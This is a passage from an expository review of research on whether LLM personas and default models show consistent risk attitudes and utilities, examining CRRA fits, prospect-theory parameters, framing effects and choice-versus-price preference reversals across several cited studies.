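Dividing both sides by 100^(1−r) gives 0.25^(1−r) = 0.5. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so 1 − r = 0.5 and r = 0.5. A persona with this coefficient must value a 10% chance of $100 at $1, because the square root of that value must be 10% of the square root of 100, or 1.

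If the persona says $10 instead, no CRRA coefficient fits both answers. $10 is the gamble's average payoff, so that answer alone would imply r = 0. Probability weighting could reconcile the two answers. A persona with r = 0.5 would say $10 if it treated a 10% chance as 32% and a 50% chance as 50%.

The two answers contradict CRRA, but they don't yet violate the axioms. Let $0 have utility 0 and $100 have utility 1. The answers then imply that $25 has utility 0.5 and $10 has utility 0.1. This utility curve is oddly steep between $10 and $25, but expected-utility theory allows it. A question with a different prize can help distinguish such a curve from probability weighting. A 20% chance of $25 has an expected utility of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so a persona with this curve must value it at $10, twice its average payoff. If the persona instead weights probabilities by the formula in the library example,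 with parameters that fit its first two answers, it will value the same gamble at about $3.50.

Real people fail the CRRA test in much this way. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hartley, Hamill and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, with no persona, to 25 graduate students whom Tversky and Kahneman had tested in 1992. The table gives the median sure amount that the model and the students valued as much as a chance of $100, and the CRRA coefficient that each of the students' answers would imply by itself.

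| Chance of $100 | Students | Implied r | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | −0.52 | $5 |
| 25% | $25 | 0 | $25 |
| 50% | $36 | 0.32 | $50 |
| 75% | $52 | 0.56 | $75 |
| 95% | $78 | 0.79 | $95 |

The students sought risk when a win was unlikely and avoided it when a win was likely, so no single coefficient r would fit a persona that imitated them faithfully. GPT-4o gave the average payoff every time, so r = 0 fits all of its answers. It evidently didn't repeat the students' answers from memory, although they appear in a famous paper.

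### Where default models start

Newer default models are mostly close to risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a gamble with equal chances of 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure counts as neutral because a model that takes any sure amount of at least 10 tokens, the gamble's average payoff, switches between 9 and 10. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they more often calculate the average payoff.

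Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models, and its caution depended more on the subject of the choice. Its certainty equivalent also moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. Higher scores on the paper's measures mean larger shifts, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four leading models in that comparison, although the paper's text calls it the more stable model. Every gamble in the study had even odds, so a model that overweights small probabilities could still have looked neutral.

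*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six default models were equally cautious when steering a drone, assigning patients to levels of urgency and investing money. In each task, the model first rated the danger and then chose an action, so models could be compared on how boldly they acted on the same perceived danger. Five of the models ranked in the same order, from most to least cautious, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking did not agree significantly with the others, so the main result depends on leaving it out. The models' sensitivity to rising danger was not consistent across tasks.

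A stable ranking of personas is also a weaker property than a stable risk attitude. A nurse persona could be more cautious than a trader persona in every lottery while both become far more cautious as the prizes grow, in which case no single risk-aversion coefficient would describe either of them.

### Personality prompts

A persona prompt has to move the model away from its default attitude, ideally by the same amount in every lottery. Hartley and colleagues tried this with seven models from 2024 and the "Big Five", the traits many psychologists divide personality into: Openness, Conscientiousness, Extraversion, Agreeableness and Neuroticism. Their prompts described each trait with a list of adjectives, with an adverb for intensity. For example, a persona low in Conscientiousness was "very messy, very irresponsible, very lazy" and so on. The researchers mostly used four of nine possible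 intensities, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high.

The researchers then gave each persona 56 gambles and asked for the smallest sure amount it would accept instead of playing, or, for gambles that lose money on average, the largest sure loss. They repeated the full set 15 times per intensity and fitted a version of prospect theory to the answers. This version values a gain by raising it to a power, which corresponds to 1 − r in the CRRA formula. A power below 1 means caution about gains. Losses have their own power, and a value below 1 there means a willingness to gamble to avoid a sure loss.

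People higher in Openness tend to take more risks for gains and fewer for losses, so both powers should rise with Openness. The table gives the rank correlation between each power and the intensity of Openness in the prompt. Correlations between -0.3 and 0.3 were not statistically significant.

| Model | Power for gains | Power for losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.46 |
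| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51 | −0.32 |

Only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet showed the human pattern, and the two Gemini models reversed it. The same persona text can therefore make one model more risk-seeking and another more risk-averse. GPT-4o did not become risk-seeking for gains at any intensity, so a researcher could use it to build a cautious persona but not a reckless one. Claude 3 Sonnet did switch from risk-averse to risk-seeking. GPT-4 Turbo followed the human pattern within the low intensities and within the higher ones, but not between the two groups, perhaps because the adjectives change there.

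On a personality questionnaire, the Openness prompts moved GPT-4o's Openness score from 1 to 5, the full range of the scale, and hardly affected its other traits. The failures therefore do not come from a general inability to play the trait. A persona can describe itself exactly as instructed while its lottery choices follow that description only loosely.

It is also unclear what the Openness prompts changed, because their low-end adjectives include "unintelligent" and "unanalytical". An extremely unintelligent persona may price a gamble badly because the model is imitating poor arithmetic rather than a dislike of risk. The Extraversion prompts seem much closer to risk attitude, since they run from "timid" and "unadventurous" to "bold" and "adventurous and daring". Yet in GPT-4o, Openness was the only trait with a significant effect on either power.

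Hartley and colleagues show that some personas shift in the expected direction, but they do not show that any persona keeps the same risk attitude across lotteries. Fitting parameters to a persona's answers produces values for any set of answers, even inconsistent ones, and they do not report how much error remains for each persona. Consistency could be tested directly with their data by fitting the parameters to half of the gambles and predicting the persona's answers to the rest.

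### Fear that refuses every gamble

The emotional personas tested by Tak and colleagues show a more extreme problem. The researchers offered Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched on, a choice between a sure amount and a chance of a larger prize, and varied the prize, the odds and the sure amount. When given no emotion, the model gambled if the gamble paid more on average than the sure amount and took the sure amount if the gamble paid less, switching sharply where the two were equal.

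When the prompt told the model to act afraid, even mildly, it almost never gambled, however much more the gamble paid. When told to act angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble paid less on average than the sure amount. People also take fewer risks when afraid and more when angry, but frightened people still respond to the size of the payoff. When the researchers instead injected the emotions into the default model's activations, its choices changed more gradually, and it still favored better gambles over worse ones.

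The axiom scores of the emotional models fell only modestly, so they barely reflect this collapse. A persona that always refuses is very consistent, but its choices reveal almost nothing about its utilities. If it prefers a sure $5 to a 10% chance of $100, its r is above 0.23. Refusing a better gamble raises that lower limit, but no refusal sets an upper one. For any r of 1 or more, the CRRA formula gives zero dollars a utility of minus infinity, so the persona must refuse every gamble that might pay nothing, and coefficients of 1 and 50 predict the same answers for these gambles.

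Loss aversion has the same problem. To measure it, Tak and colleagues offered coin tosses between a gain G and a loss L and fitted the probability of acceptance, where σ is the S-shaped logistic function:

P(accept) = σ(b₀ + b₁·G + b₂·L)

Loss aversion is −b₂/b₁, the extra gain that makes up for one more dollar of loss. If the persona accepts some tosses and refuses others, the boundary between them determines this ratio. If it refuses them all, a very negative b₀ alone fits the data perfectly, so b₁ and b₂ can take almost any values. The frightened persona refused every toss, so Tak and colleagues drew a substitute line with a slope 5% above the largest ratio of gain to loss among the refused tosses. If the most generous toss offered a gain of four times the loss, the estimated loss aversion would be 4.2, and if it offered ten times the loss, 10.5. The estimate therefore depends on which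 tosses the researchers offered, and it is only a minimum for the persona's loss aversion.

Even a persona that sometimes gambles can leave the parameters undetermined. Tak and colleagues report that fear both bends the utility curve downwards and makes the model treat probabilities as smaller than they are. But with the weighting formula they use, the certainty equivalent of a chance p of a single prize G, with nothing otherwise, is

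CE = G × exp[−(β / (1 − r)) × (−ln p)^α]

Only the ratio of β to 1 − r enters the formula, so doubling both leaves every certainty equivalent unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from such answers whether a persona has a more curved utility function or a more pessimistic view of the odds. The two effects of fear may be partly the same caution measured twice. Lotteries with two non-zero prizes would help to separate curvature from pessimism.

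The researchers also tested Qwen3-4B on gambles with unknown odds. The default model was neutral about stated risks but strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one. Prompting it with sadness slightly increased this preference, whereas sadness tends to reduce it in people. A risk attitude estimated from lotteries with stated odds may therefore not predict a persona's choices in ordinary life, where the odds are rarely stated.

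### Rich and poor at the slot machine

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play three slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. In each round, the model could bet any amount or stop. A win paid double the bet. The chance of winning was 50% on one machine and 35% on another. On the third, it started at 40% and rose after each loss. The model was not given these odds. Each persona played 50 sessions of up to 50 rounds on each machine.

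| Persona | Starting money | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 |
| Middle-income | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 |

Every session of the poor and middle-income personas was longer than the rich persona's longest session. The poor persona also bet the largest share of its starting money, averaging 13.5% per bet, compared with 4.5% for the middle-income persona. Dubedy concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces the predictions of prospect theory "without being instructed to do so".

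However, the prompt told the rich persona to avoid risk and the poor one to take it, so the order of the three results follows from the instructions. Dubedy correctly replies that the prompt did not specify sessions 34 times as long, but any model that follows an instruction does so to some degree, and a high degree is not evidence for a theory. Prospect theory predicts risk-seeking when people face losses relative to some reference point. It does not predict that poor people gamble more, and a person who walks up to a machine with $50 has not yet lost anything.

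Session length is also an unreliable measure of how much risk the poor persona wanted. The published counts imply that it chose to stop in only about five of its 150 sessions. The others reached the 50-round limit or, presumably, ended when the money ran out. Its "calculated risks" therefore meant almost always playing on, even though the 35% machine loses an average of 30 cents per dollar bet. The model gave this machine and the fair one nearly the same fairness rating, so the persona may have kept playing because it misjudged the odds. Choices under unknown odds reflect both beliefs and risk attitudes, so a risk coefficient cannot be inferred from them.

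If the personas shared one CRRA coefficient, wealth alone would not explain the difference, because a CRRA chooser stakes the same share of its money on a given bet whether it has $50 or $10,000. Either the personas have different coefficients, or caution rises with wealth, or the stated goals caused the difference. Dubedy acknowledges that the starting balances, which differ by a factor of 200, confound the comparison, and that the model may just be reproducing a stereotype of rich and poor people. Swapping the goals would help separate their effect from that of wealth. If a rich persona with the poor persona's goal plays for 37 rounds, the goal explains the behaviour and wealth contributes little.

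Under the poor persona, the model tended to bet less in rounds where it rated the risk higher. This is sensible behavior, though Dubedy calls it an internal inconsistency.

### Nine questions that can expose a contradiction

Song and colleagues estimated average coefficients for their survey personas, but these averages do not show whether each persona kept the same risk attitude across all of its questions.

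The Sydney questions are well suited to checking whether a persona keeps the same risk attitude across lotteries. In each question, the persona chooses between a sure amount and a gamble that pays 20 or 0.5. The CRRA formula gives a threshold value of r for each question. A CRRA chooser whose r is above the threshold takes the sure amount, and one whose r is below it gambles.

| Chance of 20 | Sure amounts offered | Threshold for r |
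|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4, 2, 1 | −0.40, 0.14, 0.63 |
| 30% | 5, 2, 1 | 0.22, 0.82, 1.36 |
| 50% | 8, 6, 4 | 0.33, 0.59, 0.86 |

A persona with a single coefficient, r, must take the sure amount in every question whose threshold is below r and gamble in all the others. Only ten of the 512 possible sets of nine answers fit this pattern, so a persona that answered at random would fit it 2% of the time. Someone who takes a sure 8 over the even gamble must have an r above 0.33, but someone who prefers a 10% chance of 20 to a sure 2 must have an r below 0.14, so no single r allows both choices. The students in the 1992 experiment would probably have contradicted themselves in this way.

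Song and colleagues collected all nine answers from every Sydney persona but did not report how many personas answered consistently. They modelled the coefficient r as a constant plus adjustments for age, gender, education and income, rather than estimating it separately from each persona's own answers. Two personas with the same four characteristics therefore get the same r even if one always gambles and the other never does.

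By these thresholds, the GPT-4o personas were also near the limit of what the survey can measure. Their average r of 1.387 in Sydney predicts that they would choose the sure amount in all nine questions, even a sure 1 over a 30% chance of 20. Any higher coefficient predicts the same answers, as with the frightened Qwen persona. The higher average in Hong Kong, 1.620, may therefore be a poor measure of how much more cautious those personas were.

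The language of the prompt also affected the personas' risk attitudes. When the researchers translated the Nanjing prompts into Chinese, keeping the described people and the lotteries the same, the GPT-4o personas' average r rose from 0.357 to 0.951. The real respondents' average was 0.130. That rise in r would lower the certainty equivalent of the even gamble in the Sydney survey from about 7.8 to 3.4. Translation raised o1-mini's r in Nanjing much less, from 0.229 to 0.250.

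The personas' estimated coefficients had similar distributions in every city. The distributions for real respondents varied more in shape, and in some cities they almost split into two groups. The models seem to have given every persona a fairly generic attitude.

### Noise and the size of the stakes

Comparing risk-aversion coefficients across surveys is risky even if every persona really has one. The payoffs in the Hong Kong survey are a hundred times larger, which would not change the choices of a CRRA chooser who never makes mistakes. But if choices are noisy, larger stakes can reverse which of two personas appears more risk-averse. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) proves this for a standard class of models that add random noise to the difference in utility.

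Suppose a nurse persona has an r of 0.8 and a trader persona has an r of 0.5, and both choose between a sure 8 and a gamble with equal chances of 20 and 0.5. The utility of the sure amount exceeds the expected utility of the gamble by 0.85 for the nurse and 0.48 for the trader. With logistic noise of a fixed size, the nurse takes the sure amount 70% of the time and the trader 62%, as expected. Multiplying all payoffs by 100 multiplies the utility difference by 100^(1−r), which is 2.5 for the nurse and 10 for the trader. The nurse now takes the sure amount 89% of the time and the trader 99%. A researcher who saw only the choices at these higher payoffs would conclude that the trader is more cautious than the nurse.

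*Risk Aversion Reversals* cites evidence that people do not always reverse in this way, so the problem is the combination of CRRA and constant noise. Estimates from such a model depend on the stakes the researcher used. For personas, the practical remedy is to compare certainty equivalents, which do not depend on the size of the noise if it is symmetric.

### Personalities and lotteries without numbers

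People seldom see risks described in exact probabilities. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, used 1,000 choices between lotteries described only in words. One option, for example, was described as appealing "for its consistency" but unable to bring surprisingly high rewards, while the other was described as suited to risk-takers. About 31 people answered each question, and the researchers tried to predict what share would choose each option.

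In one method, a language model answered as ten different personalities. The Pessimist avoided losses, the Optimist expected good outcomes and took more risks, and the Calculator worked out expected results. The researchers combined the ten sets of answers in a statistical model that learned a weight for each. On 100 held-out questions, the combination picked the majority's preferred option 81% of the time, compared with 87% for the same language model without a personality. The latter also had a smaller typical error in predicting the share of people who chose an option, at about 13 percentage points compared with 15.

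The result counts against the assumption that varied risk personalities make a panel more realistic. But it is limited because all ten personalities came from one psychological theory and the difference was small, at six questions in a hundred. It also concerns the average of a crowd. The Pessimist, for example, could have been perfectly consistent and still have predicted other people badly. Without stated payoffs and probabilities, a researcher cannot calculate a risk coefficient for the Pessimist, and a change in its choices might come from how the model interpreted the description.

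### What a test of one persona would need

No study here reports a coefficient for the same persona at both small and large stakes. Tak and colleagues varied the prizes but pooled the answers by the difference in average payoff, which hides any effect of stake size. There is only slightly more evidence on whether a persona's risk attitude changes with the probabilities. Hartley and colleagues included probability weighting in their model, but they report the effects of personality only on loss aversion and on the curvature for gains and losses. Their estimates of loss aversion are hard to trust because they describe the gambles they used as non-mixed, and a gamble with only gains or only losses can't be used to measure how a persona weighs one against the other.

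In GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, higher Openness made the persona bolder about gains and more careful about losses, so neither "bold" nor "cautious" alone would describe it. This is compatible with the axioms if the persona's utility curve changes shape at its current wealth. The researcher must then state that wealth in the prompt and keep it fixed. Otherwise, the same $50 may count as a gain in one question and as a smaller loss in another.

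To test this, a researcher could offer each persona a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning each of $10, $1,000 and $100,000, and then the same chances of losing each amount. The researcher would estimate the persona's curve from some of these 18 lotteries and check whether it predicts the certainty equivalents of the rest better than the default model's curve does. Hartley and colleagues asked for a price, while Tak and colleagues asked for a choice. The two methods can give different results, so the test should use the same one throughout.

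## Does rewording a choice change what a persona prefers?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and that number can't depend on how the outcome is worded. None of the four axioms states this condition, because they apply to lotteries rather than to descriptions of them. But a researcher can only present a lottery to a persona in words. If the persona answers differently when the same lottery is reworded, which is called a framing effect, its choices don't determine the lottery's utility.

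The persona that valued a library open three days a week at 0.7 might value the same library at only 0.55 when it is described as "closed four days a week". It would then prefer the library open three days to a 60% chance of the best outcome, and prefer that gamble to the library closed four days. By Transitivity, it would prefer the library to the same library. Treating the two descriptions as different outcomes, each with its own utility, avoids the contradiction. But the town has only one library to fund, and anyone who wants to count the persona's preference needs one number for it.

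Two wordings are not always equivalent, however. "Closed four days a week" may suggest that the library used to open every day, and a persona could reasonably mind the loss. A fair test uses wordings that convey the same facts. Economists call the requirement that preferences stay the same across such wordings description invariance. Procedure invariance requires preferences to stay the same across different kinds of question, so a persona that chooses one lottery over another should also name a higher price for the one it chose.

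### Wordings that made little difference

The best evidence for stability comes from default models. Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini while changing one feature of the prompt at a time:

- the language, with versions in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish
- the surface of the text, such as capital letters, punctuation, spacing and typing errors
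- the question, for example "Which option do you prefer?" or "Which of these choices would you select?"
- the labels, such as A and B, Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, or 1 and 2
- the context, with the question either alone or after a long software-engineering task

They correlated the two lists of utilities for every pair of versions and report high correlations in all five checks. When they varied the sampling temperature instead of the wording, the correlation stayed above 0.99. The number of repetitions per question affected the estimates more than the temperature did.

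These results make it less likely that the models merely react to the letter "A" or to a particular English phrase. But the researchers compared the correlations with those of randomly generated utilities. That baseline is easy to beat, and beating it shows only that the rankings are not arbitrary. A stricter baseline would be the utilities of a different model. The researchers also found in the same paper that capable models have similar utilities, so two wordings could produce a high correlation because almost any capable model would put the asteroid near the bottom.

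In the software-engineering check, the researchers also tracked the utilities of seven outcomes while revealing the task in ten steps. For GPT-4o mini, the trend lines had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07 on a utility scale from about −3 to 3. The researchers describe this drift as minimal. If the slopes are per step, the steepest line rises by about 0.6 over the whole task, which is a tenth of the scale. That could easily reverse the order of two outcomes with similar utilities, though not of two with very different ones.

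The added context was also irrelevant to the outcomes. Critics of the paper doubt that the utilities would stay the same after a long discussion of the outcomes themselves, since some models quickly adopt what they take to be the user's opinion. None of the five checks tests for this.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Changing the kind of question has a much larger effect than rephrasing it. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second.

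Suppose someone chooses an 80% chance of $10 over a 25% chance of $32, then says they would sell the first for $7 and the second for $9. If these prices are certainty equivalents, the choice implies that they prefer $7 to $9. Both gambles pay $8 on average, so choosing the safer one also suggests risk aversion, while valuing the riskier one at $9 suggests risk-seeking.

A preregistered experiment from 2026, still in draft, tested four default models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) on 28 pairs of gambles of this kind and 8 dominance checks. For each pair, the models chose a gamble in one session and priced each gamble in separate sessions. With three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions, this came to 25,920 calls.

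Let c be the share of runs in which a model chose the safer gamble, and let v be the probability that it priced the safer gamble higher, with ties counted as half. The probability that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices disagree is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher 30% of the time, the rate is (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 62%. The table gives the averages over the four models in the main prompt format.

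| Disagreement | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total | 48.4% | 30.7% |

The totals mean little by themselves, because a model answering at random would give inconsistent answers 50% of the time. But random inconsistencies would fall equally in both directions, and here one direction was more than four times as common as the other. The models also made few errors on the dominance checks, so they could compare gambles when one was plainly better.

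However the choices and prices are paired, at least |c − v| of the pairs must conflict, and this minimum leaves out the disagreement that independent noise creates. It averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning setting and 27.1% at the highest. With only ten repetitions, random answers would also produce a minimum of roughly 17%, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower, but noise alone does not account for them.

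One explanation is that a question about dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning it. Another is that the models' training data described preference reversals and the models reproduce them. The experiment cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. More reasoning reduced the inconsistency in all four models but did not eliminate it. Similarly, Ge and colleagues found that replacing stated probabilities with past payoffs changed the choices of reasoning models less than those of conversational models.

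None of the four models had a persona, but the result matters for measuring a persona's risk attitude. Hartley and colleagues asked their personas for prices, while Song and colleagues asked theirs for choices. If personas behave like these default models, asking for prices will tend to make them look more willing to take risks than asking for choices does when the chance of winning is small.

### A stable order with unstable distances

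Buchanan and Foster separated the order of a model's preferences from their strength. They asked twelve default models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason first.

The order was very consistent. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the other, all twelve models gave it the higher probability. In eleven models, at least 95.7% of the triples that could have formed a cycle did not. The figure for Claude 4.5 Haiku was 85.7%, so the paper's text is wrong to give 95.7% as the lowest score.

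These scores average over both positions of each portfolio. Without that averaging, position strongly affected choices between close options. When Buchanan and Foster offered each model the same portfolio as both A and B, nine of the twelve models put an average of more than 95% of the probability on one letter. The researchers consider this harmless, since either letter leads to the same portfolio, and it may be how models express indifference. But a bias that large could also determine the choice between two slightly different portfolios.

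The second disturbance was a third portfolio, worse than both of the others in return and in risk. A chooser with fixed utilities under the temperature formula would keep the same odds between the original two. (This is independence of irrelevant alternatives, not the Independence axiom.) The researchers scored each model by

2 / (1 + e^|D|)

where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds. A score of 1 means no change, and a score of 0.5 means that the odds between the two portfolios tripled or fell to a third. The scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model, and GPT-4o got 0.301.

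Tripling the odds of a choice raises its probability from 50% to 75%, but only from 97% to 99%. A model can therefore keep nearly the same ranking while the distances between its options change a lot. Buchanan and Foster conclude that this instability becomes visible only when the model is nearly indifferent between its options.

The score exaggerates some differences between models because it penalises decisiveness. Gemma 4's log odds respond almost forty times as strongly to a given difference in expected return as the small Llama model's do. Gemma's score corresponds to a shift worth roughly 1.8 percentage points of return, and Llama's to one worth roughly 4.1 points. By this measure, rewording affected Llama more than Gemma, although Llama had the best score and Gemma the worst.

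The researchers also rewrote the prompt, first as a compact list and then with neutral synonyms such as "select" for "choose". The two Qwen3 models still preferred the dominant portfolio every time. For the smaller model, the share of triples without a cycle was 95.7% with the original wording, 94.0% with the list and 90.1% with the synonyms. For the larger one, it was 98.3%, 96.6% and 100%. Rephrasing had only a small effect on the models' preference order, in agreement with the checks by Mazeika and colleagues, and the direction of the synonyms' effect depended on the model.

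Training can remove some of the sensitivity. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned the small Llama model to follow a nearly risk-neutral utility function and penalised it when the labels, the positions or a dominated third portfolio affected its answers. On new portfolios, it scored 0.948 on the third-option test, compared with 0.355 for an earlier version trained without those penalties. Its score for treating two identical portfolios alike was 0.994, compared with 0.606. However, the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of question, and the penalties would not necessarily make its prices agree with its choices.

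### Prices on behalf of a described person

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested something closer to personas. They gave six models a short statement of a person's preferences and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The models answered about the person rather than as them, so these were not strictly personas. The questions also involved no lotteries.

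In one kind of question, the researchers asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In the other, they gave the prices of two items and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose the person would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $500 for a flight that costs $450. The first flight leaves them $100 better off and the second leaves them $50 better off, so the second price must fall by $50 to make them indifferent. A model that gives these valuations must answer "−50" to the second kind of question to be consistent.

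For each model and each statement of preferences, Ford and colleagues looked for the set of item values that best fitted all the average answers. For five models, no single set fitted the answers in any of the nine combinations of item type and statement. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no set fitted in four of the nine. Its typical error for hotels was still the largest of all, at 44.9% of the price, so having fewer failures does not make it the most consistent model. Its answers probably varied so much from run to run that the test could not rule out chance.

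After the best fit, the errors averaged between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. Part of this gap comes from the design. For each statement about flights, the researchers could adjust 19 values to fit 38 questions, but for hotels they could adjust only three values to fit 23 questions.

They also compared the two kinds of question directly, using 48 pairs of offers per model. The table shows how often the answers differed by more than chance would explain, and how often they clearly favoured opposite offers.

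| Model | Answers differed | Opposite offers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

GPT-5.5 shows the pattern most clearly. It gave incompatible amounts for five in six pairs but clearly reversed its preference only once, so the order of the options was again much more reliable than the distances between them.

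Answers were also inconsistent within one kind of question. A model's answer for two offers should equal the sum of its answers along a chain of intermediate offers. When the chain had two steps, the answer differed from the sum in 6% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the model. In a small extra test with four chains, every model's errors were larger when the same change was divided into 8 or 16 steps than when it was divided into two.

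These failures do not strictly violate the expected-utility axioms. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent, and someone with a tight budget could break that assumption without being incoherent. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, and people's stated prices are known to depend on how the question is asked. Still, a system that converts such answers into utilities will usually get different numbers from the two methods, and nobody knows which numbers the person would endorse.

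### Personas and wording in a money game

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of a persona with the effect of wording. Open-weight models played the dictator game, in which one player divides money between itself and another player who has no say. Without a persona, most models chose a nearly equal split.

The researchers then assigned personas with demographic or social characteristics, and separately reworded the game. The personas had a limited effect, and it was weaker and less reliable in newer models. Rewording the game changed the allocations more reliably. The models kept more of the money when the prompt described the division as a currency exchange, and they behaved differently when the prompt switched from the first person to the third.

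The currency version is weak evidence of a framing effect because it hides the social side of the task, and someone who shares out of fairness has no reason to share in a currency exchange. The change of grammatical person is more troubling because the money and the players stay the same. Results about what "the user" would pay may also not hold for a persona that answers as "I".

If rewording a question changes a persona's choices more than switching personas changes the model's choices, then the differences between members of a panel depend heavily on how the researcher phrased the question. Cook and colleagues found that rewording had the larger effect in a sharing game, but this may not hold for lotteries. Tak and colleagues' frightened persona refused nearly every gamble, which shows that a persona can drastically change risk-taking when the prompt describes a strong emotion.

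### How high correlations and reversals fit together

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation over widely spaced outcomes is insensitive to small changes. Suppose that a researcher fits a persona's utilities under two wordings and gets these numbers:

| Option | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid devastates the Earth | −3.0 | −2.9 |
| A job as a fry cook | −0.6 | −0.7 |
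| A 50% chance of $100 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A 40% chance of $130 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Global poverty falls by 10% | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.999, yet the persona's preference between the two lotteries has reversed. The correlation depends mostly on the asteroid and the fall in poverty, so changes of 0.1 to the other outcomes hardly affect it.

The same holds for longer lists. Let the utilities of many outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and let each wording shift every utility by a small random amount. A correlation of 0.99 between two wordings then means that the shifts have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The chance that two options change places depends on how far apart they are:

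| Distance between the two options | Chance that a new wording reverses them |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.5 | less than 0.1% |

If the utilities follow a normal distribution, rewording reverses the order of only about 4.5% of randomly chosen pairs. But wording has the most influence when options are nearly equal in value, and common-ratio and certainty-equivalent tests of the axioms depend on such options.

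For example, GPT-4o's default utilities for sure outcomes stayed highly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, but the GPT-4o personas became far more risk-averse when Song and colleagues translated the Nanjing prompts into Chinese. The comparison is imperfect because only the second result involves personas, but both results can easily be true of the same model.

A high correlation between two sets of preferences does not establish that they belong to the same persona. For example, the simulated Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are different personas, but their utilities were almost perfectly correlated.

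Random shifts do not explain all of the errors, because the four models in the pricing experiment erred mostly in one direction. This suggests a systematic difference in how models weigh prizes and probabilities when pricing and when choosing. The errors for hotels were also large enough to matter even when the options were not close. The checks by Mazeika and colleagues always asked for a choice between two outcomes, so they could not have detected a difference between choosing and pricing. On present evidence, default models' preferences are fairly robust to rewording, but much less so to a change in the kind of question, such as from choosing to pricing.

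### Distances matter more for averages than for rankings

Rewording can change the distances between a persona's utilities while leaving most of its ranking the same. This matters little to a researcher who wants only the ranking, but it can change the result of averaging utilities across personas. Suppose a nurse persona values a new library 0.3 above a bus route, a farmer persona values the bus route 0.2 above the library, and their scales are comparable. The average favours the library by 0.05. If another wording shrinks the nurse's difference to 0.1 and leaves the farmer's unchanged, both personas rank the options as before, but the average favours the bus route by 0.05.

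The correlation between a persona's utilities under the old and new wordings does not show whether their scale has changed. If the new wording doubles every distance between utilities, the correlation is still exactly 1. With Thurstonian utilities, a wording that makes one persona more decisive will stretch that persona's scale and give it more influence on the average across personas, even if its order of preference stays the same.

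Stretching a single persona's utility scale doesn't change its choices, which depend only on the ratios of the distances between outcomes on that scale. If one wording puts a library that opens three days a week 0.7 of the way from closure to opening every day, and another puts it 0.55 of the way, the persona will accept different gambles under each wording. Researchers who intend to average utilities should therefore report how much these ratios vary with the wording, instead of relying on a correlation between lists of outcomes.

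Asking each question in several wordings and averaging the answers reduces random variation due to wording. It does not remove a bias that all the wordings share, such as the tendency to favour lotteries with large prizes when setting prices. Adding more personas would not remove it either if they all run on the same model.

### Rewording the persona

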